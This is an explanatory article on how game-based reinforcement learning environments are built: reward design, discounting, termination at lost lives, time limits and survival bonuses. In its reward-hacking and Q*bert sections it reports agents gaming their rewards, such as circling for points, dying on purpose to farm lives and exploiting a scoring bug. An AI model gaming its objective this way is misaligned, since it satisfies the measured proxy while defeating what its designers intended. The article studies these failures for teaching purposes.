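# Game-like reinforcement learning environments: how rewards for survival and score shape what agents learn

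## How a game becomes a training environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward, a numerical score. The agent acts in an environment, another program that gives it an observation, accepts an action, and returns a reward and the next observation. Much of the research uses video games, or simulations that resemble them, with lives, points and levels of rising difficulty. Several of the field's best-known results come from games, including agents for Go, the strategy game StarCraft II and dozens of titles on the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console.

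To turn a game into a training environment, designers have to decide what the agent sees, which actions it can take, what earns a reward and when a round ends. These decisions shape what the agent learns, sometimes in ways the designers didn't intend.

In *Beyond The Rainbow*, for example, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2025) connected a learning algorithm on a desktop PC to the Nintendo Wii games Super Mario Galaxy, Mario Kart Wii and Mortal Kombat: Armageddon.

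### Observation, action, reward

The rule by which an agent picks an action from what it observes is its policy. In this case the policy comes from a neural network of about 2.9 million parameters. One run of the environment from a start to an end is an episode, after which the environment resets and the next run begins. The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards weighted down:

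return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, keeps the sum finite and sets how far ahead a reward can lie and still matter. That horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99, the default in *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018), a widely used set of Atari agents. Clark and colleagues chose 0.997 instead, for a horizon of about 333 steps. They reasoned that once an agent plays well, a lower γ changes which policy is optimal, and even an agent that perfectly maximizes the discounted sum will score fewer points than it could. A reward 500 steps away keeps 22% of its value at γ = 0.997 and 0.7% at γ = 0.99.

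The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy. Most of the algorithms in this area work by estimating values, usually one for each action in each state, and they rely on a relation that carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman. In words: an action is worth the reward it brings at once, plus the discounted worth of the best action available afterwards. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025), a paper on automated driving, gives the standard form, which in slightly simpler notation is

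Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the next state. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and E is the average over chance outcomes. Suppose a checkpoint worth 1 point lies three steps ahead of a kart, with no rewards after it. The action that reaches the checkpoint is worth 1. The reward also gives value to the actions leading up to it, so the previous action is worth 0.997 and the one before that about 0.994.

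A deep Q-network, or DQN, turns the equation into a training procedure. A neural network estimates Q for the action just taken, the program computes a target, r + γ · max Q, from what happened next, and training moves the estimate slightly towards that target. The algorithm of Clark and colleagues adds six later improvements to Rainbow, an enhanced DQN from 2018. The calculation uses only the rewards, the discount factor and the way the environment behaves, so the designer's intentions affect training only as far as the rewards capture them.

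### Why researchers use games

Learning by trial and error takes a lot of practice. The Mario Kart agent needed around 160 million frames before it finished races consistently, which is a month of nonstop play at 60 frames a second. Collecting that much experience with a physical robot would be expensive. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way* that games are cheap to simulate and often run faster than real time. Clark and colleagues trained an agent on 200 million Atari frames, about 39 days of play, in under 12 hours on a high-end desktop PC.

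Graphics processors have since made the games run much faster. For *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that thousands of copies run at once on one graphics processor. The 15 games they tested run at a million steps per second or more, compared with a maximum of 360,000 for the fastest conventional version. An agent that learns from the screen image completes 100 million steps in under an hour.

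Games also have a built-in measure of success. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) gives three further reasons for using Atari games: they vary enough to require general competence, people find them challenging, and an independent party made them, so a researcher cannot bias the task, even unconsciously, towards a favourite algorithm.

That last advantage shrinks as soon as a builder starts adapting the game. Game designers spend years tuning points and feedback to help people learn to play, but Dharna and colleagues observe that these don't necessarily teach a program anything. A person knows from the start that the goal of a race is to win, but an agent that presses buttons at random may never reach the finish line, so a reward for winning alone would give it nothing to learn from. Builders therefore tend to add their own rewards for intermediate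 steps. These rewards are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the builder wants.

### What the builder has to supply

Most environments today follow the conventions of Gymnasium, an open-source library. Its two core commands are "reset", which starts an episode, and "step", which carries out one action (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, *Gymnasium*, 2024). A step returns five things: the observation, the reward, a flag for termination (the episode is over and no more reward can follow), a flag for truncation (a time limit cut the episode off), and a slot for extra information. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a newer library for graphics processors, keeps the same five.

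Towers and colleagues distinguish five functions behind the two commands. These functions produce the starting state, turn a state into an observation, compute the next state from an action, compute the reward, and determine whether the episode has ended. An existing game supplies only the function that computes the next state. The builder has to supply the other four, along with the list of permitted actions.

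For the Wii games, Clark and colleagues used Dolphin, a program that emulates the console on a PC, modified so that Python scripts can control it. To start an episode, the script loads a savestate, a snapshot of the whole emulated machine at a chosen moment. To produce each observation, it captures the screen, shrinks the image to 140 by 114 pixels and removes the colour. The agent receives the last four images together, since a single image does not show which way anything is moving. The script sends the agent's button presses to the emulator and holds each action for four frames, so at 60 frames a second the agent decides 15 times a second.

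The script determines rewards and the end of each episode from the console's memory, where the game stores positions, speeds, health and lives. The agent receives only a small grey picture, which may not show the variables its reward depends on.

| | Super Mario Galaxy | Mario Kart Wii | Mortal Kombat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Reach the last fight of the final level | Four laps of Rainbow Road against 11 opponents | Beat 15 opponents in a row |
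| Actions | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Rewards along the way | For each rise in a progress value; +1 for a life gained; −1 for a life lost | +1 per checkpoint, 100 to a lap; −0.01 per frame below 65 km/h; +1 for using an item | +1 per tenth of a health bar in damage dealt; −1 per tenth taken |
| Rewards at the end | None listed | +10 for finishing, plus a bonus for position; −10 for staying slow | +10 for beating the last opponent; −10 for zero health |
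| Episode ends | At zero lives or the end of the level | At the finish, or after more than 80 frames below 65 km/h | At zero health or after the last opponent |

Clark and colleagues explain only the reward for items at any length, but the purpose of the others is not hard to work out.

A level in Super Mario Galaxy takes a long time to finish, so the team searched the console's memory for values that seemed to track progress through the level and rewarded the agent whenever progress rose from one frame to the next. This gives the agent something to learn from within seconds. A reward of −1 for each lost life (the player has at most three) penalizes getting hurt immediately, well before the third loss ends the episode. Some builders end the training episode at every lost life, but here play continues. Gaining a life earns +1, so losing and regaining one roughly cancel, and an agent that starts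 with full lives gains nothing by hurting itself in order to recover.

Mario Kart has the most elaborate reward scheme. A three-minute race lasts 10,800 frames, or 2,700 decisions. At the starting line, the +10 for finishing is discounted by a factor of 0.997 to the power 2,700, which leaves about 0.003 points. The finish bonus therefore has almost no influence for most of the race, and the 400 checkpoints guide the agent instead. They give about 0.15 points per step, so over a horizon of 333 steps, a smoothly driven kart in mid-race is worth about 49 points.

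A kart that stays below 65 km/h for more than 80 frames loses 10 points, but most of the punishment comes from ending the episode, which also takes away the 49 points the kart could otherwise have expected. Ending the episode also saves computing time, since a kart stuck against a barrier would otherwise fill the training data with useless frames. The penalty of −0.01 per slow frame adds up to only −0.8 over 80 frames, which is smaller than the reward for one checkpoint. It is probably useful because it arrives on the first slow frame, while the action that caused the trouble is still recent, whereas the −10 comes more than a second later.

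The agent also receives +1 for using an item. Karts pick up items such as projectiles and obstacles during the race, and without a specific reward the agent often neglected them. Clark and colleagues attribute this to delay, since many items help only much later, by slowing down a rival or blocking an attack that has not come yet. A well-aimed shot early in the race might improve the finishing position, but the position bonus is then thousands of steps away, and the discounting described above reduces it to almost nothing. The team therefore rewarded item use directly, by the same amount as passing one checkpoint.

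The reward for using an item is a clear example of a proxy. It is the same whether the item hits the race leader or flies off the edge of the track. An agent that saves a defensive item for the right moment also gets its point later than one that throws the item away. The agent still learned to finish first consistently, so any wasted items did not stop it from winning. With a larger bonus or an unlimited supply of items, the same reward could have made it drive worse.

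In Mortal Kombat, the reward follows the two health bars. An exchange in which both fighters lose the same amount of health nets zero, so the agent gains only by dealing more damage than it takes. Health carries over from one fight to the next and recovers only after every third opponent, so taking damage brings the −10 and the end of all further rewards closer, in addition to the immediate −1. The agent quickly learned to dodge and relied heavily on it. Dodging is a sensible response to these rewards, and it may be a sensible way to play endurance mode too.

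Two choices unrelated to reward also mattered a good deal. In both Mario games, the team started episodes from many different points so that the agent saw later parts of the course early in training. The team also kept the list of actions short. The kart has four (accelerate, drift left, drift right, use an item), which rules out some manoeuvres, but Clark and colleagues found that having fewer actions made training much faster.

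All three agents learned to complete their tasks more than 90% of the time, while the older Rainbow algorithm stalled before completing any of them. The rewards were therefore good enough for a strong algorithm, but it is unclear which of them were necessary, because the team reported results with and without only the item reward.

### The Atari standard

Other researchers can't easily compare their results with those from three hand-built environments. The common benchmark is the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Marc Bellemare and three colleagues introduced in 2013. It does for Atari 2600 games roughly what the modified Dolphin does for the Wii. Delfosse and colleagues found in October 2026 that ALE was still the most-used benchmark in reinforcement learning.

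The Farama Foundation's current documentation, *Environments*, lists what an agent can see and do. The agent observes either the picture a human player would see, at 210 by 160 pixels in colour or grey, or the console's entire 128-byte memory. The 18 possible actions are the nine joystick positions, each with and without the fire button. By default, most games offer only the actions that have some effect.

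The ALE uses the game's own score as the reward. Farama Foundation's *RoadRunner* page describes a typical case. The player runs from a coyote along a desert road, starts with three lives, and loses one by getting caught, stepping on a mine, falling off a cliff or being hit by a truck. Picking up a pile of birdseed earns 100 points, and luring the coyote under a truck earns 1,000. Losing a life carries no direct penalty, so the agent has to learn that lives matter from the points it later fails to earn.

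Researchers compare agents by the undiscounted sum of points over an episode, but nearly always train them on the discounted sum. Machado and colleagues noted that this mismatch helps in practice, because discounting discourages an agent from delaying scoring.

With frame skip, the environment repeats each chosen action for several frames, four by default in the current version. This makes learning easier and play faster. It also causes confusion in published figures, because 200 million frames are only 50 million steps at a frame skip of four, and some papers do not make clear which they count.

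The second is sticky actions. An Atari game is deterministic, so the same button presses from the same start always give the same result. An agent can therefore score highly by memorising one long sequence of presses, without looking at the screen. Machado and colleagues tested a program they named the Brute, which does little more than memorise such a sequence. In the shooting game Space Invaders it averaged 1,432 points, while a DQN agent, which responds to the screen, averaged 673. They then gave the environment a 25% chance at each frame of ignoring the new action and repeating the previous one. The Brute's average fell to 148 points, while DQN's barely changed, at 687.

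The 25% setting was the highest at which human testers noticed no lag in the controls, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*. With four frames to a step, a new button press fails to register during the whole step only once in 256 times. A player who watches the screen can adjust, but one who repeats a fixed sequence of inputs soon falls out of time with the game. Determinism is also a reason for some caution about the Super Mario Galaxy result. Clark and colleagues credit the game's determinism for how soon their agent went from its first completed run to completing the level consistently.

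A score for Breakout means little unless the settings are known, because even the ALE has no single standard configuration. Its current release registers each game in two versions, one with a frame skip of four and a 25% chance of sticky actions, the other with neither. The second is more popular, and its users usually add frame skipping themselves. Castro and colleagues compared the published settings of four well-known agents, DQN, C51, Rainbow and IQN, and found that none had used sticky actions.

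Individual games can also cause small problems. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and must press fire to start the game and again after each lost life. The Farama Foundation warns that until the player presses fire, the screen stays still, no reward comes and the episode never terminates. Under the normal reward, an agent that never presses fire earns nothing. If a builder added a small reward for every step survived, they would be rewarding the agent for leaving the game frozen.

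### Reward hacking

That last possibility is an example of reward hacking, also called specification gaming, which Dharna and colleagues define as an agent discovering an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. This requires no intent to cheat, because the training procedure described above raises the estimated value of whatever earned reward and cannot distinguish a clever solution from a cheat.

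They divide the cases into two kinds. In the first, the reward itself is flawed, so an agent that plays by the rules of the game is rewarded for the wrong behaviour. Machado and colleagues had warned in 2017 that an agent can maximise its score by getting stuck in a loop of small rewards while ignoring the game's main goal. An agent in the boat race CoastRunners, for example, circled a lagoon for points and never finished. In the second kind, the reward may be reasonable, but a flaw in the environment, such as a bug, a missing wall or unprotected software, lets the agent collect it without meeting the challenge.

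The distinction matters because a flawed reward calls for a new reward, while a leaky environment calls for a change to the program. Experiments in StarCraft II have produced both problems. When researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, the agents let their opponents' shields regenerate so that they could damage them again. In other experiments, the agents learned to run out of the area in which they had control, and the game's built-in computer player then took over and won the battle for them. The researchers fixed the second problem by changing how the boundary worked. They could also have penalized the agents for leaving, in which case Dharna and colleagues say they would have classified the problem as a flawed reward. The distinction is blurred because the reward and the environment together define the task.

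Both kinds of weakness are easy to imagine in the Wii games. The item reward is vulnerable to the first because the agent receives it for using an item, whether or not that helps. The progress reward in Super Mario Galaxy is vulnerable to the second because it depends on memory values that resemble progress, so a glitch that raised those values would earn as much reward as normal running and jumping. Clark and colleagues report neither problem.

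It is hard to say how common such failures are. *AI Finds A Way*, published in August 2026, is the fullest recent record, with 26 cases from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented in accounts from the researchers involved, and the rest come from papers, interviews and blog posts. Not all are failures; the collection opens with agents that beat human experts using strategies no human had thought of. The collection is good evidence that reward hacking occurs in many kinds of environment, but it cannot be used to estimate how often, because Dharna and colleagues chose the cases for being surprising.

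Some separate evidence suggests that the loopholes come from the games' rules rather than from one piece of software. Delfosse and colleagues rebuilt the Atari games from scratch and checked whether agents learned the same things in the copies as in the originals. In Kangaroo and Bank Heist, the agents exploited identical shortcuts in both. The two versions run on entirely different code, so those shortcuts are most likely part of the rules.

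## Deciding when an episode ends: lives, game over and time limits

Many Atari games give the player several lives, so the designer of a training environment must choose when an episode ends. It can end when the last life is gone, which is when a human player would stop, or at every death. A time limit may also cut it off. The choice affects how much reward the agent loses by dying during training, and therefore how much risk it learns to take.

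### What a death costs

The end of an episode changes the target that a DQN trains towards. This is usually r + γ · max Q, but when an episode terminates, the target is r alone, as Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex explain in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017).

Termination sets the value of everything afterwards to zero, which is bad for the agent only if it could otherwise have expected more than zero. Almost all Atari games give positive rewards, so in those games zero is the lowest value the future can have. In an environment full of penalties, zero would be better than continuing, so the agent would have a reason to die.

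The simplest rule is to end the episode only at game over. The learner then receives no special signal when the player loses a life.

Life-loss termination instead treats every death during training as the end of an episode, even if the player has lives left. The learner receives a terminal signal, which means that no more reward can follow. Some programs then restart the game. Others continue with the next life and send the terminal signal only to the learner, a setting that Clark and colleagues call life information. The learning target is the same in both versions, but an agent that continues sees more of the later game.

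A builder can also subtract a fixed penalty for each lost life, as Clark and colleagues did in Super Mario Galaxy. Points the learner scores after losing a life still count. A time limit gives the learner no information about dying, because it depends only on the clock.

Suppose a game pays 1 point per step, each life lasts 1,000 steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. At the start of a life, the agent's expected discounted return is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or about 100, whether or not the episode continues into the next life, because rewards 1,000 steps away count for almost nothing. Now suppose the agent can make a move that pays 30 points at once but has a 50% chance of killing the player, who has another life left.

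| Rule | What the learner receives at the death | Value of the risky move | Value of playing safe | Agent's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game over only | No special signal | 30 + 100 = 130 | 100 | Take the risk |
| Life-loss termination, with or without a restart | A signal that no more reward can follow | 30 + 50 = 80 | 100 | Play safe |
| Penalty of 1 per life | −1 | 130 − 0.5 = 129.5 | 100 | Take the risk |
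| Penalty of 100 per life | −100 | 130 − 50 = 80 | 100 | Play safe |

If the episode ends only at game over, the agent expects about 100 more points whether or not the player survives the move, so it has no reason to pass up the 30 points. Ending the episode when a life is lost takes away those 100 points in half the cases, which has the same effect here as a penalty of 100 per life. A penalty changes the decision only if it exceeds 60, and a builder would need to know how many points the game awards to calculate that threshold.

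A player starting the second-to-last life will earn 2,000 more points by playing safely, but only 1,000 after an immediate death. The risky move therefore adds 30 points to the final score and loses 500 on average, so an agent maximizing that score would refuse it. Ending the episode at game over leads to the wrong choice only because the lost points are at least 1,000 steps away, and a discount factor of 0.99 reduces them to about 0.004% of their value. In this example, life-loss termination compensates for a short horizon. With γ = 0.999, safe play has a value of about 865 under the game-over rule and the risky move about 779, so the agent refuses the move.

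Life-loss termination can teach the agent the wrong choice, because it treats every death as the loss of all future reward, regardless of how much the death actually reduces later rewards in the game. If the player could immediately win back the lost life, the risky move would be a clear gain of 30 points, but an agent trained this way would still refuse it.

### What the comparisons found

The original 2015 DQN agent was trained with life-loss termination, but its developers measured its score over complete games. Roderick and colleagues found that the DQN paper barely discussed this rule, even though it was essential for matching the published results. They built their own version of DQN and trained it with and without the rule on Breakout and Seaquest, a submarine game.

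In Breakout, the agent trained with life-loss termination improved much faster. The agent trained to game over reached similar scores about halfway through training, but its scores varied much more from test to test. In Seaquest, which has longer episodes and many more moving objects, the life-loss agent did significantly better throughout. Roderick and colleagues concluded that life-loss termination helps early learning and stability, and improves overall performance in more complex games, but Seaquest was their only example of a more complex game.

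They also compared the action values from two Breakout networks, one that played well and one that played badly. When the ball was far enough away that the agent could still save it after any move, both networks gave all the actions similar values, so small errors were enough to make them choose differently. When only a move to the left would save the ball, the values were much further apart. Life-loss termination helps create that gap because it sets the future points after a dropped ball to zero, while the value of saving the ball still includes them.

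Roderick and colleagues had two theoretical reservations about ending an episode when the agent loses a life. First, reinforcement learning theory normally assumes that the starting states of episodes don't depend on the agent's policy, but under this rule they do. If an agent breaks many bricks in its first life in Breakout, its next "episode" starts with fewer bricks. Second, the rule gives the agent a strong hint that would be hard to find in real-world robotics or more open-ended games. They still thought the hint was reasonable, since human players know from the start that losing a life is bad, and they found it hard to imagine a situation in which losing one would be the best policy.

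Machado and colleagues recommended against the rule the same year. They agreed that agents trained until game over often struggle to learn the significance of losing a life. But the Arcade Learning Environment is supposed to test general ability with as little game-specific information as possible, and a signal for lost lives is game-specific. They also questioned the signal's usefulness, because Bellemare and colleagues had reported in 2016 that it could make an agent perform worse. Fan makes the same objection about game-specific knowledge in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021).

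Castro and colleagues tested both rules in 2018, averaging each result over five training runs. Life-loss termination improved performance in some of the simpler games. They also said that it hinders performance in others, but for that claim they relied on the 2016 paper, which argued that an agent trained this way can't learn the true consequences of losing a life. The improvement in simpler games is somewhat at odds with the results of Roderick and colleagues, who saw the more lasting benefit in the more complex of their two games. Neither comparison covers enough games to show which features of a game make life-loss termination helpful.

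Castro and colleagues found that the choice of termination rule could change reported scores dramatically, but that it affected DQN less than the newer agents. The published versions of DQN, C51, Rainbow and IQN had all ended training episodes when a life was lost. If a researcher trained a new agent with episodes that ended only at game over and compared it with those published scores, the difference would reflect both the rule and the algorithm.

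The worked example above follows an argument by Pohlen, Piot and colleagues in *Observe and Look Further* (2018) that ending an episode when a life is lost naturally makes an agent risk averse, because an action that ends the episode has no future value. They did not test this. Their agent learned partly from recordings of an expert human player, who could continue after losing a life, so its training episodes also ran until game over, with a limit of 50,000 steps. They used a discount factor of 0.999, which in the example is high enough for the agent to refuse the risky move without any special signal.

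Some findings hold whether episodes end at game over or at the loss of a life. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024), Lin, D'Oro and colleagues trained groups of agents that shared their experience, with one member playing each episode. Individual members often performed much worse than an agent trained alone. Episodes ended at game over, so one member could control play for a long time while the others did not act. Shorter episodes might have reduced the problem, so the team repeated the experiment with episodes that ended when a life was lost, but the members still performed worse than an agent trained alone.

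Absolute scores are less robust. Clark and colleagues trained their agent with and without life information on games from a five-game Atari benchmark, using three training runs for the version with life information. They concluded that results with and without this information are not comparable, so their main Atari scores come from agents that received no signal for lost lives.

A benchmark needs the same rule for every agent, so there is a stronger case for ending its episodes only at game over. Someone who wants an agent to play one game well has less reason to avoid game-specific information. Ending the episode at each lost life may save a lot of training in a game where every death is a serious setback, but it can steer the agent away from a good strategy if losing a life matters little or lives are easy to win back.

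### Termination, truncation and time limits

Atari experiments commonly cut episodes off after 108,000 frames, which is 30 minutes of play or 27,000 steps at four frames a step. This is a truncation, because the player might have earned more points if play had continued. The learner should therefore keep the second part of its target, the estimated value of the last state it saw. If the program reports a termination instead, the target for the last step in the example above falls from 100 to 1, even though nothing bad has happened in the game.

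The damage depends on how often it happens. Suppose that the agent never dies, that all states look alike, and that the agent can't see how much time is left. The network then has to give the same value to the last step as to all the others. If episodes last T steps, each step has a 1 in T chance of being the last, so the estimated value V settles where

V = 1 + 0.99 · (1 − 1/T) · V

V is 99.6 with a limit of 27,000 steps, so the error hardly matters, but it is only 67 with a limit of 200 steps. A builder who shortens episodes to speed up training can therefore badly distort the agent's estimates by confusing the two signals.

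The opposite mistake is to report a real death as a truncation. The learning algorithm then counts expected future rewards that the player can't earn after dying, so the agent has much less incentive to stay alive. If the task itself has a deadline, such as a race that ends after two minutes, reaching the deadline is a proper termination. The agent also needs to observe the time remaining, since the same position is worth less with one second left than with a minute left.

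Researchers disagree about whether episodes should have a time limit and how long it should be. Fan found that most recent work used 30 minutes, whereas Machado and colleagues had used five minutes. An agent that scores steadily and never dies would earn six times as many points under the longer limit without playing any better.

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) proposed having no maximum episode length. Fan considers this unreasonable because in some games, such as Kangaroo, an agent can go round in circles forever. The frozen screen in Breakout causes the same problem. Fan prefers a 30-minute limit, partly because it requires the agent to reach a high score quickly.

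However, a time limit makes it harder to distinguish between agents that can survive beyond it, because their scores mostly reflect how fast they earn points. To make comparison with earlier work easier, Toromanoff and colleagues recorded scores at both five and 30 minutes during training. This avoids training a separate agent for each limit.

An episode can also end when the agent stops making progress. The minimum speed in Mario Kart works roughly this way. It ends the episode if the kart gets stuck, but not if the kart drives in fast circles. A rule based on the time since the last checkpoint would end the episode in both cases, although it might also cut off an agent taking a long route to a larger reward.

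Episode length also affects how researchers should measure training. In many games, better players last longer. Machado and colleagues point out that if every agent trains for the same number of episodes, those that learn a good policy early get more experience, which can exaggerate their lead. Life-loss termination would complicate the count further by splitting one game into several episodes. Measuring training in frames avoids both problems.

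### Two exploits in Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and loses a life by jumping off the edge. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter trained agents on this game and seven others for *Back to Basics* (2018). One of their Q*bert agents learned to benefit from losing lives, and another exploited a bug to earn points until the time limit.

The team used an evolution strategy, which doesn't estimate the values of states. In each round, the program makes 798 copies of a neural network, adds small random changes to each, and lets every copy play an episode. It then ranks the copies by score and moves the original network towards a weighted average of the best 50. The method has no discount factor, so a point at the end of an episode counts as much as a point at the start.

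Chrabaszcz and colleagues let each episode continue through all the player's lives, up to 25,000 steps, so that the agents could learn strategies that spanned several lives.

One agent learned to collect some points at the beginning and then stop trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so it could repeat this over and over.

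Each cycle leaves the Q*bert player with the same number of lives and a higher score. Roderick and colleagues had found this kind of situation hard to imagine, although Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not show that repeating the cycle was the best possible way to play. Dying can help the player in other games too. An agent trained on Road Runner learned to die on purpose at the end of the first level, which kept it out of the harder second one.

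If the episode had ended at the first death, the Q*bert agent could not have repeated the trick and would have received the points for only one enemy. A penalty for each lost life could also have discouraged the trick, but only if the penalty was larger than the points for the enemy. The reward scheme from Super Mario Galaxy would not have worked, because its +1 for gaining a life cancels its −1 for losing one.

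The strategy follows the rules of the game and raises the score, so it doesn't need fixing if the builder wants the agent to score points. But the score is a poor proxy if the builder wants the agent to complete levels.

Some agents did not learn to manage their lives well even when episodes were long. In Seaquest, most of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' training runs produced agents that dived to the bottom of the sea and fired left and right, occasionally hitting something. These agents did not respond to running out of oxygen and soon died. They still scored far above random play, which the researchers think made it hard for the evolution strategy to move on to anything better.

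The other Q*bert exploit used a bug. The agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms began to blink, and the game did not advance to the second level. The score rose rapidly, reaching almost a million points before the time limit. The standard human score for comparison is 13,455. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know what caused the bug.

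The agent couldn't trigger it reliably. In 30 test games with the same network, 22 ended with a low score. The average score was 263,242, with a standard deviation of 433,050, so the average is a poor description of any individual game. The two other training runs with the same settings averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

The test games differed only in that the agent did nothing for up to 30 steps at the start. This was often enough to make the exploit fail, which suggests that the exploit depended on precise timing. Machado and colleagues had already mentioned a Q*bert bug that an agent could exploit with a perfectly timed sequence of actions, though it may not be the same one. They gave it as a reason not to rely on random starting positions alone, because the game remains predictable once play begins. They recommended sticky actions instead, which disturb the timing throughout the episode.

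## Rewarding the agent for staying alive

Builders often add a constant to the reward for every step, which changes how much an agent gains or loses when an episode ends. The constant can be a survival bonus, which is a positive reward for each step the agent stays alive or upright, or a step penalty, which is a negative reward meant to make the agent finish quickly. The agent gets the same amount whatever it does on a given step, but the constant still matters because the agent can often influence how many steps there are.

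### What a constant adds up to

A reward of b on each of T steps has the discounted value

b + γ·b + γ²·b + … + γ^(T−1)·b = b · (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

Multiplying the sum by γ moves every term one place along, so subtracting the result from the original sum leaves only b − γ^T·b. Dividing this by 1 − γ gives the formula. With b = 1 and γ = 0.99, the sum is 9.6 after ten steps, 63 after a hundred, and almost exactly 100, its limit, after a thousand.

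If an episode never ended, the constant would add the same 100 to the value of every option, and the agent's choices would not change. Its sign matters only when some actions make the episode longer or shorter.

Suppose a level gives a bonus of 1 per step, and its exit gives a reward F and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, leaving now is worth F, while waiting one step and then leaving is worth 1 + 0.99·F, which is more whenever F is below 100. The same comparison holds at every later step, so if the exit reward is 50, for example, the best policy is to walk in circles in front of the exit and never leave.

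A step penalty has the opposite effect. Suppose each step gives a reward of −0.1, dying gives −1, and reaching a goal 100 steps away gives 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the step penalties add up to about −6.3 and the discounted goal reward is 10 × 0.99^100, or about 3.7. Walking to the goal therefore has a value of about −2.7. Dying at once has a value of −1, so an agent that maximizes its return will walk into a hazard if one is within reach.

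Without discounting, the rewards for the walk would total exactly 0, which beats −1, so a builder who simply added up the rewards would think the scheme was safe. With γ = 0.99, the agent heads for a goal up to 79 steps away, but dying gives it a higher return if the goal is any further.

The incentive to die is stronger early in training, because an agent that has never reached the goal has no reason to value it. In its experience, staying alive means losing 0.1 a step indefinitely, which is worth −10. Even if the goal is only 20 steps away, the agent may learn to die before ever finding it.

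*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) shows this effect in a case simple enough to plot completely. A motor has to balance a simulated pendulum upright. The policy sets the motor's force by multiplying the pendulum's angle by a single number, θ. The penalty at each step is the square of the angle plus the square of the force, and there are no positive rewards.

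When episodes run for a fixed time, a θ of about −0.1 balances the pendulum and has the lowest penalty overall. A θ near 0 lets the pendulum hang down, which saves effort, and a learner that starts nearby can get stuck there. The team then ended the episode whenever the pendulum tilted more than 2 radians (about 115 degrees) from upright. This stops the agent from settling into the hanging position, but it creates a new trap at θ = 0.5, where the motor pushes the pendulum past the limit, ending the episode and its penalties. Hämäläinen and colleagues thought earlier work had paid too little attention to the danger of combining negative rewards with termination.

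### Survival as the only reward

In some games, an agent can learn to play well from a survival bonus alone. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, note that a reward of +1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough to get a high score in Breakout, though they give no figures. The player loses a life by missing the ball, so an agent that stays alive keeps returning it and breaking more bricks.

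Rewarding survival works only if the ball is in play, because the agent would earn the same reward in the frozen game described earlier. In a game with a safe corner, an agent given this reward would learn to hide there.

Burda and colleagues raised the point because they wanted to train agents without any reward from the game, and the end-of-episode signal reveals part of the task. They removed it, so death became an ordinary transition. Their agents received a reward only for reaching screens they could not predict well, but they still learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict easily. An agent can learn to survive without any reward for survival, as long as dying takes it somewhere less rewarding.

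Other work treats survival as the goal itself. In *On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016), the aim is to maximize the probability that an agent stays alive for a given number of steps. That probability is a product of the chances of surviving each step, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is the form reinforcement learning needs. The reward for each step is then

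r = log P(alive at the next step)

Yoshida proves that the expected sum of these rewards is a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability of surviving throughout, so increasing the expected sum also raises the lower bound on the probability itself.

The test environment is a grid of nine squares with two objects, one of which is food. The agent's battery runs from 0 to 100 and loses 1 each step, and eating the food restores 5. The chance of surviving a step is highest when the battery is at 60 and falls to 20% when it is at 20 or 100. Eating the other object halves the chance of survival. The agent does not know at first which object is food. Yoshida reports that the agent learned to survive using this reward.

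This definition of survival can lead an agent to make different choices than a bonus of 1 per step would. Suppose it has to choose between two routes, each 100 steps long. One has a 50% chance of killing it on the first step and is safe afterwards. The other has a 1% chance of killing it on every step.

| | Chance of surviving all 100 steps | Sum of log rewards | Average number of steps survived |
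| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One large risk at the start | 50% | −0.69 | 50 |
| A small risk on every step | 37% | −1.01 | 63 |

The logarithmic reward favours the first route, while a bonus of 1 per step favours the second, even without discounting. A survival bonus rewards the agent for surviving longer on average, which is a different aim from reaching the end.

Yoshida's rewards are also never above zero, because the logarithm of a probability can't be positive. The derivation adds them up over a fixed number of steps. But in an ordinary environment where death ends the episode, dying would stop the penalties, so the agent would have the same incentive to die early as the agent with the step penalty.

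### A bonus alongside other rewards

Survival bonuses are most common in simulated walking, where they are added to a reward for moving forward. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) tested three sizes of bonus on Walker2D, a flat, two-legged figure in a physics simulator. The figure earns reward for forward speed and loses some for effort, collisions and straining its joints. The researchers trained it ten times with each bonus, then measured its performance without counting the bonus so that the results were comparable.

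With no bonus for staying alive, the figure learned to fall forward. With the simulator's default bonus of 1, it learned to walk. With a bonus of 5, it balanced without taking a step.

The result for a bonus of 5 is surprising at first, because a walking figure receives the bonus too. A perfect walker would always earn more than a figure standing still. But a learner isn't a perfect walker, and each fall costs it all the bonuses it would have received later. Suppose that walking adds 1 point per step and carries a 0.5% chance of falling on each step, while standing still is completely safe. With γ = 0.99, the values are:

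| Bonus per step | Standing still | Walking | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 67 | Walk |
| 1 | 100 | 134 | Walk |
| 5 | 500 | 401 | Stand still |
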